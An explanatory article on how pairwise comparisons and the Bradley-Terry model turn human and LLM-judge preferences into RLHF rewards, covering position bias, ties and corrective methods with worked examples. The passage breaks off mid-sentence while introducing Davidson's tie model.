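# How pairwise comparisons and Bradley-Terry reward models bias what AI systems learn from preferences

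## How does a choice between two answers become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it when no formula or test can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with the tone of an explanation or the quality of a poem. Usually, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The rater may be a person or another AI model, called an LLM (large language model) judge. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such pairwise comparisons to give any answer a single score. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that score highly.

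Turning a choice between two answers into a numerical reward requires an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If raters choose roughly this way, the learned scores track what they value. Otherwise, the scores can diverge from what raters value, and how much harm this does depends on the kind of divergence.

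Pairwise comparison is one of several formats for judging answers. A rating is a score a rater gives one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. A ranking puts several answers to the same prompt in order from best to worst. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, often weighted, that a rater uses to check an answer.

### One prompt, two answers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper on teaching language models to summarise Reddit posts, shows in a simple form how a choice becomes a reward. In one of its sample posts, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is at the beach the next day. One machine-written summary mentions the beach and asks what to bring. Another adds that this is his first date, that the two will cycle there and that he is nervous. Suppose a rater picks the fuller summary, A, over the other, B.

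For each comparison, the reward model receives only the post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary. The training formula doesn't include how long the rater hesitated, how much better the chosen summary seemed, or which summary was on the left.

The reward model is itself a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. It takes the post together with A and outputs a score rA, then does the same for B and outputs rB. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a predicted probability:

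P(A beats B) = σ(rA − rB), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores are equal. The difference rA − rB is the reward gap, Δ. Training then minimises a penalty, or loss, on every record:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice, so minimising it is maximum-likelihood fitting. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. If the chosen answer trails by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes its score up and the other answer's score down, even after they cross.

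If many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them pick A, the average loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals that share, σ(Δ) = p, which gives Δ = log(p / (1 − p)). A win rate of 73% means a gap of about 1, and a win rate of 95% means a gap of about 3.

| Share of raters who pick A | Fitted reward gap Δ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 73% | 0.99 |
| 88% | 1.99 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
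| 99% | 4.60 |

The reward gap between two answers grows faster as the share of people preferring one of them nears 100%. Going from 95% to 99% adds more to the gap than going from 50% to 73%, so a few stray votes on a lopsided pair can change the fitted gap a lot.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, because (rA + 10) − (rB + 10) = rA − rB. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Lambert (2026) makes the same point about the formula in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the comparisons do not determine whether a summary that scores 2 on one post is better than a summary that scores 1 on another. Researchers set the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* set it so that the human-written reference summaries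 averaged 0.

In the last step the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher-scoring answers. The quantity it maximises for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) − λ log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π is the policy and π₀ is the model from which it started. The second term is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for answers that it now gives much more readily than the starting model did, and λ sets the price. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only near the answers on which it trained. When the summarisation researchers optimised lightly, raters liked the summaries better; when they kept going, quality fell, and in the end the reward model's scores ran opposite to the raters' preferences. An added constant cancels here as well, since it lifts every answer to the prompt equally. (Whether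 the policy depends on the size of the gaps or only on the order of the answers is a separate matter.)

### From lifted weights to language models

The mathematics is much older than its use in AI. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone extended research on how reliably people tell two similar stimuli apart to judgments of quality and opinion, such as the excellence of school work. He modelled the variation in people's judgments with the normal distribution. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the logistic version in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already worked out an equivalent for chess tournaments in the 1920s. With suitable scaling, the normal and logistic versions give probabilities that always differ by less than 0.01, so the choice between them rarely matters.

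In his later review of the subject, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports as the most notable users. Part of the model's appeal is that many lines of reasoning lead to it. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several and adds another, a proof that under plausible constraints the model is the simplest one for pairwise data, by an explicit measure of simplicity. That is a good reason to start with the model, but it isn't evidence that raters behave as the model assumes.

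The modern use dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The researchers likened the learned reward to a chess player's Elo rating, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text. Their raters picked the best of four continuations, and their loss becomes the Bradley-Terry loss when there are only two. The Reddit summaries followed in 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the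 same method to general instructions, using about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts.

Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons over ratings mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. Ziegler and colleagues report that raters struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Both groups were drawing on their experience during development, and neither paper reports a direct test of the two formats with human raters. The closest is an experiment in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which used a simulated rater that knew the true reward. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact scores on the robotics tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely in size, but neither format won consistently on the Atari games. The early case for comparisons was therefore sensible but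 thin, and part of it concerned how easily a network fits the labels rather than how well people supply them.

Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. He describes developers hiring data vendors and agreeing on detailed instructions for the raters. A smaller contract, at around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Some rating interfaces offer five points from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an early one at Anthropic had eight points and no tie. Whatever the scale, developers commonly reduce the rating to which answer was chosen and which was rejected before training. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that almost everyone does this and keeps any ratings on the side.

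By his account, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, though the lecture says "very few" have. He points to Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples available. The mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is also unknown. Outsiders can therefore test these biases on a few public datasets and in their own experiments, but they can rarely check how large the biases are in the data behind a commercial system.

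### Why raters have to disagree

Each record shows only whether a rater chose A or B, not how much better the chosen answer was. The Bradley-Terry model estimates that difference entirely from how often raters disagree about the two answers. If raters were perfectly consistent, a tiny improvement and an enormous one would both win every time, and the labels would give the order of the answers but not the distances between them.

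Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* restates his law, which links the separation between two stimuli to the probability that an observer tells them apart correctly. Ideally, a single observer judges every pair several hundred times. In language-model training, most pairs get few labels, often just one. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to five raters each, and did so to measure agreement. The reward model therefore has to pool information from similar pairs, and its "win rate" for any one pair is inferred from the others. Pooling also mixes one person's inconsistency with real differences between people.

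Raters often disagree about which answer is better. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose labels were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater picked the favoured answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

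### What the model takes for granted

Reading distance off disagreement works only if the disagreement has no other source. In plain words, the standard model assumes the following.

- Each answer to a prompt has one score. Accuracy, tone, length and harmlessness all have to fit into a single number that holds against every rival answer.
- The noise is the same for every rater and every prompt. Otherwise a close call by careful raters and a clear win judged by careless ones can produce the same win rate.
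- Order has no effect. The formula contains no term for which answer came first or stood on the left.
- There are no ties. Either A wins or B does, and the two probabilities add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues did let raters answer "equally good", and entered it as half a win for each side.
- Judgments are independent of one another.

None of these assumptions holds exactly. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, an early paper on Thurstone's law, shows the problem with assuming equal noise. It describes three specimens whose perceived quality varies more for some than for others. B beats A in 71% of judgments and C beats B in 71%, yet one of the two distances is one and a half times the other. A model that assumes equal noise would estimate the two distances as equal.

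The comparisons are also not independent. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. Misreading one of the nine affects the eight pairs that include it. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together as one training example.

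Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and RLHF's track record supports this. The important questions are where the approximation fails and how those failures affect the reward.

### Random error, attenuation and directional bias

A rater who misreads a summary or clicks the wrong button makes a random error. These errors don't favour either answer, and the noise they add to the estimated scores shrinks as labels accumulate.

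A steady rate of slips also pulls every win rate towards 50%, and no amount of data removes this effect. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, an answer that would otherwise win 95% of comparisons wins 90.5%, and a standard Bradley-Terry fit gives a reward gap of 2.25 instead of 2.94. An answer that would otherwise win 73% wins 70.7%, and its gap drops from 0.99 to 0.88. This shrinking of reward gaps towards zero without a change of order is called attenuation. The shrinkage need not be even. Here the large gap loses nearly a quarter and the small one about a ninth, and no gap can exceed 2.94, however good the better answer is. Christiano and colleagues included the 10% in their model to correct for this. Attenuation is even easier to correct when every gap shrinks by the same factor, because halving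 all rewards has the same effect on the policy's objective as doubling λ.

Directional bias is an error that systematically favours one position, feature or kind of answer. Suppose B is better than A by 0.3, which would win it 57% of comparisons without bias. If A is longer and raters' bias towards length adds 0.5 to its score, A leads by 0.2 and wins 55% instead. Collecting more labels only makes this wrong ranking more certain. Changing λ does not help either, because the reward model still rewards length.

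In the Reddit experiments, the researchers had raters make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. The larger model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edits made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. An overall accuracy score would have almost completely hidden this drop. The experiment does not show how much of the model's preference for length came from the raters' labels and how much arose in fitting, though people also chose the improved version less often when it was shorter.

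## Does the order in which two answers are shown change the result?

The order often changes the result when the rater is an LLM judge. There is less evidence for human raters, and any effect looks small. Whether a position effect biases the learned reward or only weakens it depends largely on how the developer decides which answer goes first.

### A position term in the formula

Davidson and Beaver added the missing term for order to the Bradley-Terry formula in *On Extending the Bradley–Terry Model to Incorporate Within-Pair Order Effects* (1977), and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use their extension to measure the habits of individual LLM judges. When A appears first, the formula becomes

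P(A beats B) = σ(Δ + γ)

Let Δ be answer A's score minus answer B's, and let σ be the logistic function. In a Bradley-Terry model with a position effect γ, the probability that A wins is σ(Δ + γ) when A appears first and σ(Δ − γ) when it appears second. The position effect is positive if going first helps an answer and negative if going second helps. If two answers are equally good and γ is 1, the first wins 73% of the time.

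Since the reward model scores one answer at a time, it can only inherit a position effect from the labels.

Suppose a developer compares an old model with a new one and always shows the new model's answer second. The log-odds that the old model's answer wins are then Δ + γ for every pair, and the standard fit treats the whole sum as the reward gap. This is directional bias, and like a bias towards length, it can give the worse answer the higher reward. The reward model's input doesn't identify which model wrote an answer, but the reward model can learn to reward any habit of style or length that distinguishes the two. A partial imbalance causes a smaller error. If γ = 1 and one model's answer is shown first in 75% of pairs, two equally good answers get rewards 0.47 apart.

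Now suppose the developer randomises the order, so that A comes first half the time. A's overall win rate is

½ [σ(Δ + γ) + σ(Δ − γ)]

With Δ = 1 and γ = 1, A wins 88% of comparisons when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If each answer comes first equally often, A wins 69% overall, so the position effect shrinks the learned gap from 1 to 0.80. The gap would shrink by the same amount if γ were −1, because each answer would still get the advantage equally often.

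| True gap Δ | Learned gap, better answer always second, γ = 1 | Learned gap, random order, γ = 1 | Learned gap, random order, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.61 | 1.83 |

Cai and colleagues prove that, for any finite γ, averaging the two orders pulls a win rate towards 50% but never past it, so the better answer still leads. When γ is 1, small gaps lose the largest share of their size, about 21%, while the loss on very large gaps levels off at 0.43. Random slips instead reduce large gaps the most.

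The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. With γ = 1 and random order, the win rates imply gaps of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.67. No set of three scores fits all of them, because the first two gaps sum to 1.60, not 1.67. The mismatch is small here, but it grows with γ.

### Human raters

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the human judgments in one of Nvidia's public datasets. The vendor aimed for three to five people per pair. Each person first rated both answers on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said which was better and by how much. On average, people preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, and in the rest the averaged preference rounded to zero. Most of the difference came from slight preferences, which favoured Response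 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%.

Raters seem to have favoured the second answer, but the figures don't prove a position effect because they don't come from a swap test, in which raters judge the same pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or the answer that raters read last may have made a stronger impression. Response 2 also scored higher for helpfulness in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. That fits the first explanation, since each rating is for a single answer. It doesn't rule out the second, because raters had both answers when rating them, and a recency effect could have raised those ratings too.

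Even if position caused the whole difference, the effect would be small. For pairs that are otherwise evenly matched, a split of 41.6 to 36.5 corresponds to a γ of about −0.13, which would shrink reward gaps by less than 1% if the order were random. It would be worse if both explanations were true, because part of the raters' preference for slot 2 would then be counted as quality in the models that filled it.

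Another set of human judgments shows the opposite pattern. For *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of LLM judges, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Excluding ties, annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgments on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality. Only one person labelled each pair, so it is again unclear whether annotators favoured A's position or the answers shown there were better.

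Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled test in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They had crowdworkers judge 750 pairs of answers in both orders, and counted a result as biased if the rater chose the same position both times. Raters chose the more favored position both times in 20% of pairs. Random choice would give about 25% for each position, so the crowdworkers' bias did not exceed chance.

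The 25% expected by chance is a lenient standard, though, because an attentive rater picks the better answer in both orders and should score well below it. A preference for one slot would show up as a difference between the rates for the two slots, but Koo and colleagues report only the higher rate for people. If the other rate was also near 20%, the crowdworkers were inconsistent but favoured neither slot, whereas if it was near zero, they preferred one. The result is therefore compatible with either no position effect or a moderate one.

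The average can also be near zero when a few people have strong habits. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) describes a method for estimating a separate γ for each crowdworker. Some careless workers always click on the same side, while others do so only when a choice confuses them. A developer can use the estimates to drop these workers' labels and keep everyone else's. The method assumes, rather than shows, that γ is zero for most people, which is plausible for careful raters.

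### LLM judges

Early LLM judges often chose answers by their position. Lee, Phatale and colleagues showed three PaLM 2 models the same pairs in both orders for *RLAIF* (2023), a paper on replacing human raters with AI. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. Choosing at random would give the same position twice in 50% of cases, so the smallest model's result may reflect confusion as much as a preference for one position. Koo and colleagues found clearer position preferences in other models from that year. Falcon, with 40 billion parameters, chose the first answer in both orders for 74% of pairs, and Baize, with 7 billion, chose the second for 95%.

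More recent judges still change their verdicts when the answers are swapped. In a test on 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of cases for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising inside chatbot answers, reports an average inconsistency rate of 31.4% across eight judges, with 24.4% for the most consistent one. Long answers can increase the effect. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from random choice. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that position also matters among the score options of a rubric.

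A verdict can change after a swap because of a position effect or because the judge answers inconsistently. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, separates the two by having Gemini 3 Pro choose between human and AI edits. When the researchers repeated a comparison in the same order, Gemini gave the same verdict 83% to 87% of the time. When they reversed the order, the AI editors' win rates changed sharply, in favor of whichever video came first. To compare Gemini with people, the researchers always put the human edit first and took the majority of three runs. Majority voting reduces random variation but doesn't reduce the position effect γ, which here favored the human editors.

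Mikhailov and colleagues give the most detailed recent comparison. They put each pair to twelve judges in both orders and computed a position score, which counts +1 when the judge prefers the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie, and then averages. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Position score | First slot chosen in both orders | Second slot chosen in both orders | Verdict unchanged by the swap |
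|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Mean of all twelve | +0.14 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

Stronger judges are steadier, but a position score near zero doesn't guarantee a steady judge. Qwen3-32B has almost no average lean, yet it changed its verdict on 31.9% of comparisons. In about a third of those it stuck to a slot, first or second about equally often. In the rest it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. (The figures for Qwen2.5-7B are less secure, because it gave usable verdicts in both orders only 60.4% of the time.)

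The number of flips depends on both γ and how close in quality the two answers in each pair are, so it doesn't measure γ alone. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) estimate the position effect directly in *BayesJudge*. They paired machine-written summaries from the SummEval dataset and showed each pair to three judges in both orders, using settings that minimise randomness. Their statistical model estimates the quality difference of each pair together with one position parameter per judge, β. This parameter shifts the log-odds by 2β, so γ = 2β. The last column below applies the averaging formula to these estimates, ignoring ties.

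| Judge | Estimated γ | Second slot chosen in both orders | First slot chosen in both orders | What random order leaves of a true gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 68 pairs | 38 pairs | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 273 pairs | 27 pairs | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 794 pairs | 1 pair | 0.04 |

The uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's position effect includes zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the largest effect and would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining judges lets opposing position effects cancel. But their estimates for all three judges lean towards the second summary, so a simple vote among these judges would still favour it.

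GPT-4o-mini favours the second slot here but the first in the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues. The two groups used different tasks and prompts. A judge's γ is therefore not fixed, and an estimate from one task may have the wrong sign for another.

A fixed order can also make a judge look much better than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a judge that reads two replies together and learned to favour the first. In the original test, the preferred reply always came first, and accuracy peaked at 95.2%. On the training data, where the order was random, accuracy rose only from 60% to 70%. The researchers had checked for an order problem by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, but their check could not detect a constant bonus for the first reply. They took it as a good sign that scores before and after the swap moved in opposite directions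 (a correlation of −0.94), but a constant bonus leaves that correlation unchanged. When they later split each score into a part from content and a part from order, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part.

### What the remedies cost and what they miss

Randomising the order takes almost no effort, and for human raters it is probably enough. If position explained all of the lean in the HelpSteer2 data, random order would leave reward gaps nearly unchanged. It works much less well for a judge that strongly favours one position, because it turns the bias into noise, and more labels are then needed to detect a real difference. With a true reward gap of 1 and no position effect, the better answer wins 73% of comparisons, and about 18 labels are enough to distinguish that from an even split at the usual 95% level. With the γ of Claude Haiku 4.5, the better answer wins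 51%, and the same test needs roughly 9,000 labels.

Random assignment also does not guarantee equal shrinkage across criteria. In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, the average position score was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness. If shrinkage follows the same pattern, a reward that sums the two criteria would give relevance less weight than the developer intended.

A common alternative is to ask the judge about both orders and count a flip as a tie. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) compares two dialogue systems this way. A system wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and every other combination is a tie. This doubles the number of calls to the judge, so 500 comparisons took 1,000 calls.

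What the rule achieves depends on what the developer then does with the ties. Write p₁ for A's chance of winning when it comes first and p₂ for its chance when it comes second. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A's total share is

p₁p₂ + ½ [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂] = ½ (p₁ + p₂)

which is exactly the average that random order gives. A true gap of 1 with γ = 1 still comes out as 0.80. The second call makes the estimate more precise, but the attenuation remains.

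If the developer throws the ties away, the odds that A rather than B won both times are

p₁p₂ / [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = e^(Δ+γ) × e^(Δ−γ) = e^(2Δ)

The position effect cancels, and every learned gap is twice the true one. A uniform doubling is harmless, since a change in the KL penalty λ can offset it. But the cancellation requires the two verdicts to be independent draws, and a judge that gives nearly the same answer every time doesn't supply those. Discarding also removes mainly close pairs, which leaves the reward model with less to learn from about fine distinctions. With a strong habit, little of the data survives. At the γ of Claude Haiku 4.5 and a true gap of 1, the judge would pick the same answer in both orders for about 3% of pairs. Nor does a flip mean that the answers are equally good, only that position decided the verdict. (A deliberate "equally good" from a rater needs a tie model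 of its own.)

Some judges give probabilities as well as verdicts, and Lee and colleagues averaged these over the two orders. Averaging probabilities shrinks gaps just as random order does. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the true gap if the formula with γ is right, because (Δ + γ) and (Δ − γ) average to Δ. In the earlier example, win rates of 88% and 50% have log-odds of 2 and 0, which average to the correct value of 1. This again requires one extra call per pair, as well as access to the judge's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

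That correction works only if position adds a constant to the log-odds. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives an example where it doesn't. A judge picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% of comparisons picks machine-written text 90% of the time. Over both orders, machine-written text wins only 58% of comparisons, although the underlying preference is 90%. Averaging the log-odds gives 77%, which is closer but still too low.

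Estimating each judge's position effect, γ, as Cai and colleagues do in DIAL, keeps it out of the scores from the start. The developer has to record which answer came first and vary the order enough to separate position from quality. If one model's answers always come first and another's always come second, collecting more labels can't separate them. Showing some pairs in both orders is enough, provided the comparisons link all the answers. Showing A before B, B before C, and C before A also works, because the true gaps cancel and the three log-odds add up to 3γ. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with a known position effect, estimates from a single order stayed far from the correct value, while estimates from paired orders converged on it.

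Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, in both orders, on three sets of human preferences. In one test they took five order-sensitive judges and kept mostly one display order, with only 5% of comparisons swapped. A standard fit that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human choices. The fits that included γ stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position.

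The method's main weakness is that it gives each judge a single γ. Mikhailov and colleagues found that position effects differ between criteria and between sets of prompts in different languages, and GPT-4o-mini's position effect even reversed direction between studies. One average value will overcorrect some comparisons and undercorrect others. A developer can estimate γ separately for each kind of task, but every split leaves less data per estimate. If a judge almost always picks the same slot, the fit may have no finite solution, and the verdicts contain little information about quality.

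None of these methods affects a preference that stays the same in both orders. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer passes every swap test. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons after both orders were combined, while people chose it in 60.2%.

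## What happens when a rater must choose between equally good answers?

If raters guess when two answers seem about equally good, forced choice shrinks the learned reward gaps, but the better answer still gets the higher reward. If they follow a rule instead, such as choosing the longer answer, the reward model learns the rule as though it were quality. There is little direct evidence on whether human raters guess or follow a rule.

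### A formula with room for ties

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added ties to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount their reasoning: a judge's senses may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference, so the judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. The formula becomes

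P(A beats B) = σ(Δ − log θ)

P(B beats A) = σ(−Δ − log θ)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The tie parameter θ is at least 1, and log θ is the threshold. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model returns. At θ = 3, two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If A is better by 1, it wins about 48% of judgments, B wins 11%, and the rest are ties.

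People differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared the same 150 pairs of answers from a language model before and after training. The last two columns below show the results of fitting the Rao-Kupper formula to each person's counts, assuming for simplicity that every pair has the same reward gap.

| Rater | Wins | Ties | Losses | Fitted θ | Fitted gap Δ |
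|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 2.9 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 3.7 | 1.13 |

The third rater called 19 more ties than the second, yet the fitted gaps are almost identical. With only 150 pairs, some of that agreement must be luck. Based on these counts, though, θ = 3 seems realistic for a worked example.

### If raters guess

Most preference datasets contain no ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what this does to the reward if raters really behave as Rao and Kupper describe. Imagine that raters first have three options: A, B or a tie. The developer then returns to the tied pairs and insists on a winner, and the raters pick one at random. A's total share of wins is

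P(A beats B) + ½ P(tie)

The standard fit chooses the learned gap whose predicted win rate equals that share. Solving for it gives

learned gap = Δ + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ)) ]

With θ = 3 and a true reward gap of 1, A wins 47.5% of comparisons outright and gets half of the 41.5% that are ties. That gives A a total win rate of 68.3%, from which a Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 0.77.

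The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it attenuates the gap, pulling it towards zero but never past it. A larger true gap always gives a larger learned gap, so the answers keep their order. At θ = 3, very small gaps shrink by a quarter, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. The arithmetic is the same as for a random display order with a position effect of γ = log θ, so guessing also makes the gaps slightly inconsistent with each other.

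For existing datasets, Liu, Ge and Zhu propose correcting the loss during training. A sound correction would predict a 68% win rate for a reward gap of 1, instead of the usual 73%, so that a reward model with the right gap fits the forced choices. The algorithm as printed appears to do the reverse. It treats the model's current gap as the shrunken one, works back to a larger gap, and puts the larger gap into the ordinary loss. If the true gap is 1, the model then fits the data when its own gap is about 0.58, which is worse than no correction. (The researchers' code may differ from the printed steps.)

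Their experiments measured accuracy and win rates, not the size of the gaps, so they don't settle the matter. They trained models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of more than 160,000 dialogue comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO has no separate reward model and defines an answer's reward by how much more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did. With the correction set to θ = 5, a very small model's accuracy on held-out choices rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. In their theory, random guessing doesn't change the order of answers, so this gain must have another cause, perhaps the larger training steps that the altered loss produces on close pairs. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2.

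Liu, Ge and Zhu also had the two judges mark ties in the HH-RLHF data. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553, at most about 2% of the dataset, whereas the three people above marked 34% to 47% of their pairs as ties. To test the effect of ties, they trained on subsets with a higher share of them. A policy trained with the Rao-Kupper formula beat one trained with ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties rose, and it won clearly when every pair was a tie.

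That result is weak evidence that tie labels improve a model. In DPO every reward gap starts at zero, which is already the ideal gap for a tie, so training only on ties should leave the policy unchanged. In effect, the starting model beat a policy that had learned from arbitrary winners. This is decent evidence that forced labels on tied pairs can do harm. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no human-labelled ties, which they describe as scarce and expensive to collect.

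### If raters follow a rule

The outcome changes if raters don't break ties at random. Suppose θ = 3 and two answers are equally good, but one is longer. Half the judgments would be ties. If raters give all of them to the longer answer, it wins 25% + 50% = 75% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit makes its reward higher by log 3, or 1.10, solely because of its length.

The longer answer gets the same bonus when the answers differ in quality. If it gets every tie, it loses only when the shorter one wins outright, so it wins with probability σ(Δ + log θ), where Δ is its true lead. A shorter answer that is better by 1 therefore ends up 0.10 behind in learned reward. This directional bias is smaller when the rater favors length less consistently. If the longer answer gets 60% of the ties, two equal answers end up only 0.20 apart.

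The clearest evidence that raters use such a rule comes from the HelpSteer2 preference data, for which Wang and colleagues instructed raters to prefer the shorter of two answers that were otherwise tied. This rule favors the opposite kind of answer from the one in the example, but it has the same kind of effect on the reward. Although a developer may well want shorter answers, the size of the bonus for brevity then depends on how often raters see ties, not on how much brevity is worth. How faithfully the raters followed the instruction is unknown.

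How raters choose between equally good answers is harder to tell when they have no instruction for breaking ties. Mikhailov and colleagues found that people lean towards longer answers, but this doesn't show how they break ties, because the finding covers clear wins as well as close calls, and longer answers are sometimes better. A direct test would be to record which pairs raters consider tied, make them choose anyway, and compare the length, tone and position of the winners with those of the losers.

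### If the developer deletes the ties

Many developers delete close pairs to avoid arbitrary labels. Chen and colleagues note, for example, that Meta discarded pairs with similar answers before applying DPO to Llama 3. Whether deletion distorts the remaining gaps depends on how ties arise.

Under the Rao-Kupper model, deleting ties inflates the gaps. With θ = 3 and a true gap of 1, A wins 47.5% of comparisons and B wins 10.9%. Without the ties, the odds are 4.35 to 1 in A's favor, so the standard fit gives a gap of 1.47. The table compares the three treatments at θ = 3 for pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

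| True gap Δ | Share of ties | Learned gap, raters guess | Learned gap, longer answer gets every tie | Learned gap, ties deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.38 | −0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.77 | −0.10 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.61 | 0.90 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.54 | 1.90 | 3.98 |

Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. He started from a principle called Luce's choice axiom, which requires that A's chance of winning divided by B's equal e^Δ, however often raters call a tie. His formulas are

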